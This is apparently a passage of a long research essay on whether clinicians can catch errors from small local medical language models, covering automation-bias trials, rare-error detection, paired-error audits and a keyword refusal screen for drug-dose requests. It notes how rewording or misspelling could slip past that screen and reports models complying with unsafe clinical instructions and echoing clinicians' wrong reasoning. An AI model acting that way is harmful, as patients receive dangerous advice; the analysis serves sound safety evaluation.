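These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three, so they understate what happened when it was wrong. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, its first-choice diagnosis must have been right in about 62% of the flawed ones:

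2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7

Some of those doctors never saw the flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the remaining 30% performed like the first group, the doctors who read the flawed advice reached the right diagnosis about half the time. This estimate is rough because the doctors who consulted ChatGPT may have been those least sure of their own answers.

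The trial compares good AI advice with bad AI advice and has no group of doctors working alone. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect good advice improving the first group's performance rather than bad advice harming the second's. The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course was useful, because every participant had taken it, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists 50 enrolled doctors, six more than the results cover, a noticeable difference in a trial this small.

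An older experiment suggests how much experience protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues, whose work Sánchez describes, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

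When the AI's suggestion was correct, all three groups of radiologists gave correct ratings about 80% of the time, within three points of each other. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would therefore judge them equally good and miss the difference in how well they catch errors.

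An omission by the AI, unlike a wrong suggestion, gives the reader nothing to disagree with. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately raised the share of cases in which the AI was wrong, but the result matters for any system that relies on clinicians to notice omissions.

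A clinician reviewing AI output can find less than she would have found alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to well below its level without AI.

### Showing a warning beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and this time both groups received them. One group also saw two cues. The first showed how accurately ChatGPT performs on standard tests, so that the doctors would not expect it to always be right. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.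 The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the results of three language models from different families.

The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the true gain could be close to one point. This gain can't be compared directly with the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the second trial used a newer model and different doctors. The second trial also had no group with error-free advice, so it is unknown how much the errors lowered scores.

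The overall score doesn't show what happened when the traffic light was wrong. A green light beside a flawed recommendation might make a doctor less careful than no light at all, so the benefit to a clinic would depend on how often flawed recommendations get a green light. The traffic light is also awkward for a clinic with a small local model, because producing the rating takes three more models, and a clinic with access to three capable models may not need the small one.

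### Why catch rates range from a fifth to three quarters

Other experiments have found higher detection rates than the studies described so far, which make human review look weak. Fox and colleagues collected several of these results in their paper on omissions. Bedi and colleagues found that clinicians identified 50.4% of omissions when they read with the source document beside them. In a test by Shen and colleagues, 12 radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the gaps in reports with missing words. *Black Box Warning* cites an earlier study of electrocardiograms that a machine had misread as atrial fibrillation, a common disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, which implies that they rejected it in the rest.

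| What the reviewers checked | Reviewers | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with a wrong suggested rating | 27 radiologists | 20% (inexperienced) to 46% (very experienced) |
| AI-drafted replies to patients | 20 primary care doctors | about 33% |
| Omissions, with the source document alongside | clinicians | 50% |
| Reports with missing words | 12 radiologists | 62% on average |
| Electrocardiograms with a wrong automated reading | clinicians | about 75% |

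The rows do not all measure exactly the same thing. In the first row, a radiologist who rejects a wrong rating but then chooses another wrong one counts as a miss, even though she noticed a problem. But the differences between the rows are too large for scoring alone to explain.

Much of the spread probably comes from how easily the reader can check the output. A report with a missing word may stop making sense, so the radiologist can spot the error from the text alone. A clinician can check a machine's reading of an electrocardiogram against the tracing, and doctors learn to recognise the pattern of atrial fibrillation. A mammogram rating is a judgement, so the clinician can check it only by assessing the mammogram again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research that fits this explanation, in which people deferred to the machine more often as its output became harder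 to verify.

Having the source open helps clinicians catch errors, but they still miss many. In Bedi and colleagues' study, clinicians who had the document beside them caught only half the omissions. Fox and colleagues call that figure an optimistic upper bound. A doctor with patients waiting is unlikely to reread the whole source.

Time probably matters too, though none of these experiments varied it. The doctors in the first Lahore trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than twice what a clinical officer in Walusimbi and colleagues' Ugandan district may have for a whole consultation. Fox and colleagues give a small example of the effect of speed. A physician on their team graded the importance of 24 facts from consultations in just under eight minutes, or about 20 seconds each, and disagreed with the automated grade on 15. After reviewing those 15 again with the machine's reasoning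 on the screen, the physician changed five grades to "critical". One was for a patient with a cough and signs of a clot in the calf, which together suggest that a clot may have reached the lungs.

Fox and colleagues conclude that the reviewer missed the context on her quick pass. They may well be right, since the combination of cough and calf signs is serious. But automation bias could also explain why she changed her mind after reading the model's reasons, and the exercise cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

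The experiments also differ from practice in how many outputs contain errors, which could raise or lower the catch rate. The share with errors was far higher than a clinic would expect from a good commercial product: 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study, 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and half of the cases in both Lahore trials. Frequent errors might make reviewers more alert, in which case catch rates would be lower in practice than in the experiments. Biro and colleagues suspect that reviewers became complacent even in their study, because most of the drafts were correct and, they argue, complacency grows with reliability.

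A small model makes more errors than a large one, so its readers may stay more alert, but this has not been tested. The Lahore doctors faced errors in half their cases and were still misled, although with only six cases they had little time to learn that the advice was unreliable.

Some of the errors that clinicians appear to miss may not be errors. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether the errors flagged by an automated checker were genuine. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When clinicians disagree about whether something is an error, any reviewer's decision will seem wrong to some of them. This matters a good deal when judging whether a note should have mentioned a normal examination, but hardly at all for a missed ketoacidosis.

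### A figure that is not a catch rate

*One note in three*, by Fox and colleagues, describes a preprint in which an AI scribe company compared its product's notes with clinicians' own notes for 385 consultations in five countries. Unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, and a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. These figures do not show that the clinicians caught a quarter of the faulty notes, although that ratio would agree with Biro and colleagues.

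The division is valid only if every note the automated reviewer flagged was faulty and those notes included all the ones the clinicians flagged. Neither assumption is safe. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, changing the automated reviewer's instructions more than tripled the share of notes it flagged as faulty, so a fourfold difference between two reviewers may reflect little more than different standards. The company treats the figures as lower and upper bounds on the error rate. They show that clinicians reading without help flag fewer notes than a machine tuned to find errors, but they don't establish which is right when the two disagree.

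A physicians' pilot by Taylor and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues also cite, is a little more encouraging. Doctors evaluated 356 notes that AI had drafted from their own consultations and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of their scribes' notes under a strict standard. The two studies used different notes, so comparing these figures doesn't give a catch rate either. But the doctors could clearly find missing content when they had been present at the consultations and were asked to look for it.

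### Evidence that doctors do not simply defer

Doctors do not always accept what a model suggests, even when it is right. Goh and colleagues, whose trial Sánchez describes, gave 50 doctors a set of complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the doctors using it had simply copied its answers, they would have scored about as well.

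That eases the concern that doctors defer too readily to the model, but it doesn't show that they review its output well. Good review means using sound advice as well as rejecting unsound advice. Goh and colleagues' doctors left much of the sound advice unused, and the Lahore doctors took some of the unsound advice. Goh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poor questions to the model and a reluctance to abandon a first impression, but did not test them. Scepticism alone would not solve the problem, because a clinic that told staff to distrust the model could catch more errors but lose much of the model's benefit.

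Automation bias may also have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. A midwife who phones a tired colleague instead of consulting a model can also get a wrong answer, and on this evidence she is about as likely to believe it as she would be if it came from the model.

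The strongest evidence in favour of AI with human review comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 participants, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per thousand, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per thousand, compared with 1.76 without it). The reading workload fell by 44%. Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but radiologists evidently still do better overall with a system that is right often enough.

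MASAI, however, tested a narrow task in which the system marked a place on an image and the radiologist could look there. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI support has worked in screening but has not clearly worked for open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. This explanation is plausible, though no trial has tested it directly. A small local model that answers a nurse's free-text question is much closer to open-ended diagnosis than to screening.

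### The likely reviewers of a small local model

The reviewers in these studies were doctors, many of them specialists. Both Lahore trials and Goh and colleagues' trial used large cloud language models and written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a newer trial that came closer to practice, in which an AI made spoken-language suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. That trial also reported a sign of overreliance, but its consultations were simulated. Applying any of these results to a nurse using a 4-billion-parameter model on a phone therefore takes some guesswork.

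Most of the evidence suggests that she would catch a smaller share of errors than the doctors did. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research that found non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and in Dratsch and colleagues' study the least experienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead. She also has less time, and often nobody to ask. Her advantage is that she can examine the patient, which the doctors reading written cases could not do. When the screen showed a warning of eclampsia, the midwife in Luweero took a blood pressure to see whether the advice made sense.

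Even at the doctors' catch rate, review may not offset a small model's higher rate of harmful answers. Ren found harmful answers in 16% of cases with a 4-billion-parameter model and in 6% to 9% with models of about 30 billion. If reviewers caught a third of the small model's harmful answers, as Biro and colleagues' doctors did with faulty drafts, harmful answers would remain in about 11% of cases, more than the larger models produced without review. To match the larger models' unreviewed rate, reviewers would have to catch between 44% and 63% of the small model's harmful answers. Some reviewers in the table caught that share of errors, but they were mostly radiologists looking for missing words or clinicians reading a tracing.

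A clinic can find out which of these figures applies to its own staff by mixing known errors into a set of practice outputs, as Biro and colleagues did, before using the system with patients. If the catch rate is one third, a hundred planted errors spread across enough staff would measure it to within about nine percentage points. The exercise should include omissions as well as false statements and give staff no more time than they have on an ordinary working day.

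## Rare errors, and errors that clinician and model share

Suppose a clinic plants a hundred errors in practice outputs and its staff catch half of them. That result is an average, and Premise 3 requires more than a good average because it also covers edge cases. If staff catch common, minor errors much more often than rare, dangerous ones, review can look effective while leaving most of the danger in place.

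### What an average catch rate can hide

The formula for the harm left after review shows how, with *n* for the number of errors of each kind, *w* for their severity and *c* for the catch rate:

H = Σₛ nₛ × wₛ × (1 − cₛ)

The figures in this example are invented. A model makes 100 errors, of which 95 are routine and five occur in edge cases.

| | Errors | Severity of each | Catch rate | Harm before review | Harm after review |
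|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95 | 1 | 60% | 95 | 38 |
| Edge cases | 5 | 20 | 10% | 100 | 90 |
| All | 100 | | 57.5% | 195 | 128 |

The reviewers catch 57.5% of the errors but remove only 34% of the harm, because they catch severe errors less often than mild ones. Five errors account for 70% of the remaining harm.

A clinic that tried to raise its average catch rate could also put its effort in the wrong place. If staff learned to catch 80% of routine errors instead of 60%, the average would rise to 76.5% and the remaining harm would fall by 19 units. Catching 30% of edge-case errors instead of 10% would raise the average only to 58.5%, but would reduce the harm by 20 units.

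These results depend on the severity weight for edge cases. With a weight of 5 instead of 20, review would remove about half the harm, and with a weight of 100 it would remove 18%.

The formula also assumes that an error does no harm once someone has caught it, which is optimistic if the clinician asks the model to try again. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, ran seven AI systems on 300 cases, releasing each patient's evidence in stages, and examined what happened after a system's first error. When told only to reconsider, the systems fixed the error 24.8% of the time. When told the problem, the right action and the reason, they fixed it 73.6% of the time, but 30.2% of the corrected runs then introduced something new and potentially unsafe. A clinic should therefore count an error as caught only when the clinician ends up with a sound decision.

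### When the clinician and the model are wrong together

The 10% catch rate on edge cases is invented, but there are good reasons to expect a low rate. The most basic is that the clinician and the model may lack the same knowledge. A nurse who has never seen a rare complication of pregnancy can't correct a model whose training data barely covered it.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that this overlap is the central test of a clinical model, because a second opinion reduces error only if it fails on different cases from the first. Clinicians and models go wrong in different ways, which gives some reason for optimism. Tired doctors make more mistakes and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, while models invent references and change their answers when the same facts come in a different order. In a study the paper cites, Zöller and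 colleagues gave physicians and language models the same 2,133 written cases and found that the models' errors differed more from the physicians' errors than from each other's.

Errors with different causes can still occur on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues draw a parallel with a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than expected by chance. Some inputs are harder than others, and even programs written independently can fail on the same ones.

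A second invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 900 of a clinic's 1,000 cases are ordinary and 100 are hard. The clinician and the model are each wrong in 5% of the ordinary cases and half of the hard ones, and neither influences the other. Each is then wrong in 9.5% of all cases. They would both be wrong in about 27 cases, 25 of them hard, whereas someone who knew only the 9.5% figure would expect about 9.

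To find out how far this happens in a particular hospital, Amoei and colleagues propose a *paired-error audit* before the model goes into use. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The model, fixed in one version, gets the same information. Evaluators then score both against a standard they set in advance and sort the cases into four groups. The paper illustrates this with hypothetical percentages, which give these counts for 1,000 cases:

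| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

In the 80 cases in the lower left, the clinician is wrong and the model might help correct the error. In the 60 in the upper right, following the model would replace the clinician's right answer with a wrong one. In the remaining 15, the *shared errors*, both are wrong. The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The observed rate is 1.5% (95% interval 0.9% to 2.5%), or 2.1 times as high.

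The same table gives a rough upper limit on the catch rate. The unaided clinician is wrong in 15 of the 75 cases that the model gets wrong (20%), compared with 8.6% of the cases it gets right. Even if she always kept to her own judgement, she would correct at most 80% of the model's errors, unless something in the model's answer prompted her to reconsider. The paper also calls for hospitals to report the correlation coefficient, but in this example it would be only about 0.10, which could easily make the overlap look negligible.

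Amoei and colleagues want a hospital to set its limits before the audit, and they suggest rejecting a model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. Serious cases should have a separate, tighter limit. If the margin of error straddles the limit, the hospital has to examine more cases or restrict the model to kinds of case where overlap is low.

A limit that strict is hard to meet, even for a good model. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. In 1,000 cases, chance alone would produce about seven shared errors, but the pair could have no more than two to pass. At the pace of the Ugandan test of EaseHealth, about 87 assessments in five days, 1,000 cases would take two months and 20,000 would take more than three years.

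The audit could also understate how often clinician and model make the same error in the cases where a small clinic would use the model. It compares the two on every case, but the nurses Ren had in mind would consult the model when they were unsure, which is when their own answers are most likely to be wrong.

The clinician and the model can become less independent once they see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis by Everett and colleagues of 58 cases from a randomised trial. When the model answered after the clinician, it reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that models given a clinician's incorrect reasoning made worse diagnoses and repeated harmful next steps that the clinician had suggested. If a nurse types "I think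 this is gastritis, what should I give?", the model may therefore agree with her instead of checking her diagnosis.

For this reason, Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's answer, and that an independent second clinician review disagreements. Buyers would demand evidence of how the model fails and access to its logs. Instead of checking a fixed share of outputs, reviewers would concentrate on rare, unusual or urgent cases and on warning signs such as unsupported citations. The hospital would repeat the paired count during use, since a model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors overlap more with the clinicians' own. Named people would have the power to suspend the model.

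The proposal has no results yet. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published such a four-way count for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. Parts of the proposal would be hard to follow in the places that benefit most from local models, where there may be no second clinician. But recording a judgement before seeing the model's answer takes only a little time, and it gives the nurse something to compare with that answer.

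### Why people miss rare errors

Even a clinician who has the necessary knowledge may miss an error because she seldom sees one like it. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a target among other items on a screen and varied how often it was present. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the searches, 16% of those in a tenth, and 30% of those in one search in a hundred. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the *low-prevalence effect*.

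Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the practice had missed 30% of the same cancers during routine work. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six radiologists in the later session.

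Evans and colleagues acknowledge that routine work and the test session differed in more than the share of cancers, and these other differences may explain some of the extra misses. The usual explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely find. Under the standard model of such decisions, if this alone had raised misses from 12% to 30%, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. The comparison is imprecise because there were only 50 healthy cases.

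The wider evidence supports the usual explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The increase in reluctance was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Clinicians reviewing AI output seldom get that feedback, so the effect may be weaker in a clinic. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which suggests the published average may be too high.

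A small model's frequent mistakes may not keep reviewers alert to its rare ones, because detection seems to depend on how often people meet each kind of error rather than errors in general. The evidence comes from an analysis of a game in which players looked for illegal items. They met illegal items often but still missed many of the unusual ones. Of the 78 items, 30 appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that the detection rate rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. By analogy, a nurse who corrects clumsy dosing advice every day could still overlook the one answer a year that misses a clot.

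This is still an analogy, because the experiments involved looking at pictures. None of them asked people to search for errors in a paragraph of advice, which have no particular shape or place. Some errors may be easier to catch in text because a sentence can contradict what the reader knows, but omissions could be harder to catch because they leave nothing on the page to find.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the low-prevalence effect both in individual annotators and in their pooled answers. Pooling usually reduced misses, but not when only 10% of items were positive and individuals already missed more than half of them. A majority vote increases misses when each independent reviewer is more likely to miss an error than catch it. If three such reviewers each miss an error 60% of the time, the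 majority misses it 65% of the time. Letting any one of the three stop the output would cut misses to 22% but cause more false alarms.

### Whether a better model makes its readers less careful

A clinic could respond by choosing a model that makes fewer errors, but this may help less than expected if readers pay less attention to a model that is usually right. If a better model halved the number of errors from 100 to 50, but the share that readers caught fell from 60% to 20%, 40 errors would go uncaught with either model.

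Evidence that people relax in this way goes back to aviation research. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who monitored by hand. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* describes a flight simulation with 40 participants. People were substantially worse at detecting failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it changed every ten minutes, so constant reliability, whether high or low, seems to encourage inattention.

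In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications, some with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time and effort on them. The result shows that a model's accuracy alone cannot predict how well the model and the person reviewing its output will do together. However, this is one experiment in hiring, and MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, shows that a good system can improve results even if its users relax somewhat.

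Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a mathematical version of the trade-off. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer who looks for *V* minutes overlooks an existing error with probability e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Repairing an error costs *R* minutes, and letting it through costs *c* minutes later on. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost should stop when another minute of checking saves just one minute of expected cost:

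q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ = 1

Rearranging gives

q × e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side is the share of all drafts that still contain an error after checking, and the right side does not contain *q*. As long as the model is bad enough to be worth checking, an ideal reviewer therefore spends more time on a worse model's drafts but lets errors through in the same share of all drafts. With Lijo's illustrative values of 5 minutes for κ, 10 for *R* and 600 for *c*, that share is about 0.85%.

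That would be a good argument for a small model if the clinic had ideal reviewers. Ren's 4-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers in 16% of cases, and a model of about 30 billion might do so in 7%. Using Lijo's values, the reviewer should check each answer for about 15 minutes with the smaller model and 11 with the larger. A clinical officer with five minutes for the whole consultation doesn't have time for either. If she spent all five minutes checking, errors would get through in 5.9% of cases with the smaller model and 2.6% with the larger, so the model's quality would matter as much as it did before review.

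Lijo's result also assumes that anyone who looks long enough finds the error. That is reasonable for a figure the reader can compare with a source, but it fails for an edge case where the nurse does not know the right answer and cannot look it up.

The reviewer also has to know roughly how often the language model is wrong. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value lets through up to ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking financial briefs. Given an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment involved no people, but *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians, reports a similar pattern. Clinicians who trusted AI drafts more checked them less completely, and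 those who had seen errors checked more. On average, they verified 70% of the content, though the survey acknowledges that some may have skipped only the passages they considered safe. Skipping those passages is a sensible way to save time when errors are familiar, but it is likely to miss unfamiliar ones.

Evidence from working clinics is scarce. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of language-model decision support in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it made an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of encounters, most often by suggesting an inappropriate medicine or omitting a critical diagnosis. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

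This implies that they fully rejected the harmful advice about 41% of the time, which is within the range from experiments where errors were much more common. Review therefore did not collapse when errors were this rare. But harmful advice in one encounter out of 13 is still fairly frequent, and the overall figure does not separate familiar prescribing mistakes from unusual cases.

### Planting errors by type and severity

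A clinic can measure its own catch rates on rare errors by planting them, provided it sorts them beforehand. It could grade severity on Chen and colleagues' scale, which runs from 0 (no foreseeable harm) through mild and moderate to 3 (a credible threat of death, permanent disability or major organ damage). Their results also suggest planting errors in the decisions that lead up to a diagnosis. Among runs on hospital cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included a decision with moderate or severe potential harm. An audit limited to wrong final diagnoses would miss problems such as an early plan to send a high-risk patient home.

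*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) sorts planted errors into eight types, which a clinic could use as a template, although the reviewers in that study were language models. They were good at detecting wrong doses, units, codes and patient identifiers, worse with missing steps, and particularly poor with misreported clinical values. They also seemed better at detecting the most severe errors, but most of those were wrong doses, which they detected well at any severity. A clinic should therefore plant both severe and mild errors of every type. Otherwise it may conclude that its staff notice dangerous errors in general when they notice only wrong doses.

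The audit also needs correct outputs, to show how often staff reject good advice, and enough errors in each group to estimate the catch rate. If staff caught five of 50 planted edge-case errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 4% to 21%. If they caught one of ten, it could be from 2% to 40%.

Planting false advice among real patients' cases is dangerous because a clinician might act on it. Evans and colleagues avoided this by giving the inserted mammograms fictitious names and keeping them out of the official reports. They also had approval from an ethics board and written consent from the radiologists. The method worked because the radiologists read the images in batches, hours or days after the women had gone home. It could also test doctors who check draft notes or messages in batches, but not a midwife with a patient in front of her, who would know at once that the case on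 the screen was invented.

For her, the clinic would have to use practice sessions. People find more errors when errors are common, so a session in which half the outputs are faulty will probably overestimate the share she catches. Planting one error per hundred outputs would be more realistic, but 50 errors would then require 5,000 outputs, which would take the 15 Ugandan facilities together more than nine months at the pace of their test. A short session with frequent errors is still worth running if the clinic treats the result as an upper estimate, because a midwife who misses most planted edge-case errors when she expects them is unlikely to do better on an ordinary night.

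Planting errors does little to improve vigilance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into simulated screening did not raise detection above that of two readers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

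Planted errors are also limited to those the auditors have thought of, whatever the sample size. The edge cases that both the clinician and the model get wrong may be ones the auditors don't know about either.

### How many clean cases are enough

Instead of measuring how often staff catch a rare error, a clinic might try to show that the model hardly ever makes one. It would run the model on many cases, have experts check every output, and hope to find no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *k* clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

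p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1.2%, or one in every 84 patients. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such cases. Even if all of the roughly 87 assessments in the Ugandan test had been free of serious error, the true rate could have been as high as 3.4%.

The requirement is hard to meet because, after a single serious error, the clinic would need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. Even a model with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error.

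These figures apply to the mix of cases in the test. If 5% of a clinic's patients are edge cases, a test of 250 cases contains about 12 of them, and finding no errors in those 12 is compatible with an error rate of 22% on edge cases. To measure that rate, a clinic has to collect edge cases deliberately, which again requires knowing what they are.

No single health post can check 3,000 outputs, but clinics with similar patients can pool their results if they install the same local model file and use the same settings and instructions. Catch rates are harder to pool because they depend on who reviews the outputs. The count of error-free cases has to start again with each new version of the model.

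## Refusing whole classes of request

A clinic that can't check thousands of outputs can instead stop the system from answering the questions where rare, dangerous errors would do the most harm. Premise 4 is that it can do this without losing too many useful answers. Scope refusal, which means refusing whole classes of request, is the simplest method because it doesn't require estimating whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong.

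### How Aletheia screens a request

In July 2026, Walusimbi and colleagues described Aletheia, an offline diagnostic system with scope refusal for Ugandan hospitals and health centres. It runs a 3-billion-parameter model on an ordinary laptop. Their example is a clinician who asks "what dose of gentamicin for a 3 kg neonate". Gentamicin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing. They expect a model of this size to answer with a number regardless of its instructions, and they consider a wrong dose the most harmful output the system can produce.

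Aletheia handles each request in this order:

1. The clinician types the patient's details or a question.
2. A screening program searches the text for two kinds of words: a *request marker*, which indicates that the clinician is asking for something, and a *hazard marker*, which indicates a dangerous subject such as a drug dose.
3. If the text contains both markers for a forbidden class, the program refuses and the language model never starts.
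4. Otherwise, the system can offer a saved assessment of a matching case, or run the model, which takes 40 to 60 seconds.

The five forbidden classes are requests for children's or weight-based doses, doses of controlled or sedative drugs, other drug doses, prescriptions, and lethal doses.

The screen requires two markers because ordinary medical histories mention many drugs and doses. Walusimbi and colleagues give the example "gave 500 mg ceftriaxone at 0600, creatinine now 180", which records an antibiotic dose and a kidney test result but contains no request. A screen that used the hazard marker alone would reject this note, and the model would lose information it needs.

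The developers chose these classes by how much harm a wrong answer could do, rather than how often the model is wrong. In their small evaluation, Aletheia's first-choice diagnosis was right in eight of ten cases, but it scored only 20% for recommending medical tests. They note that the scoring counted some clinically acceptable recommendations as failures. Even so, the screen allows requests for test recommendations, which are the system's weakest task.

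### What 21 probes can show

Walusimbi and colleagues tried the screen on 21 new pieces of text. It refused nine and passed 12, and was right every time. If those probes were a random sample of what clinicians type, the calculation for error-free runs in the previous section gives these limits, at 95% confidence:

| Possible error | Relevant probes | Errors found | Highest rate still compatible |
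|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong decision | 21 | 0 | 13% |
| A forbidden request gets through | 9 | 0 | 28% |
| The screen refuses harmless text | 12 | 0 | 22% |

The second row matters most for safety, but the test provides little evidence about it. A larger test would be easy to run because the developer settles the right decision for each probe beforehand, so no doctor has to grade the results, and a computer can run thousands of probes quickly. If none of about 300 forbidden requests got through, that would support a claim that fewer than 1% do. Collecting requests that resemble what tired clinicians write would be harder.

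Walusimbi and colleagues don't list the markers or report a test with reworded requests. A screen that looks for particular words might miss "gent" for gentamicin, a misspelling, or a question in Kiswahili or Ateso, two languages the developers hope to support. It might also miss "3 kg, septic, is 15 enough?", which contains neither the drug's name nor the word "dose". Because the screen requires two markers, it would stop only about 90% of forbidden requests if it recognised each marker in 95% of wordings and the misses were independent. A clinician who has been refused also has a reason to reword the request until it gets through.

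The screen checks the clinician's question but not the model's answer. Aletheia's training included advice on immediate treatment, so a permitted question about managing a sick newborn could produce a dose that nobody requested. Clinicians can also correct and save an assessment, which Aletheia can later show unchanged, with its date and origin, for a patient with matching symptoms, sex and age group. The developers describe a check of saved text for patient identifiers but none for doses, so a dose that a clinician added for one child could reappear for a child of a different weight.

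### Telling the model to refuse

An easier method is to add a sentence to the model's standing instructions. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a sentence changes models' behavior. The study appeared as a preprint in March and in *Communications Medicine* in September.

Researchers gave 20 models 601 cases involving an unsafe request, and in each case the model chose one of four actions, two of them harmful. In one case, a patient's record called for repeat blood tests within a week, but the model was told not to arrange them, to reduce workload. Some versions of the cases added pressure, such as an order from a superior. Some also included a short reminder to verify or escalate, rather than proceed, if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

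| Cases | Harmful choices without reminder | Harmful choices with reminder |
|---|---|---|
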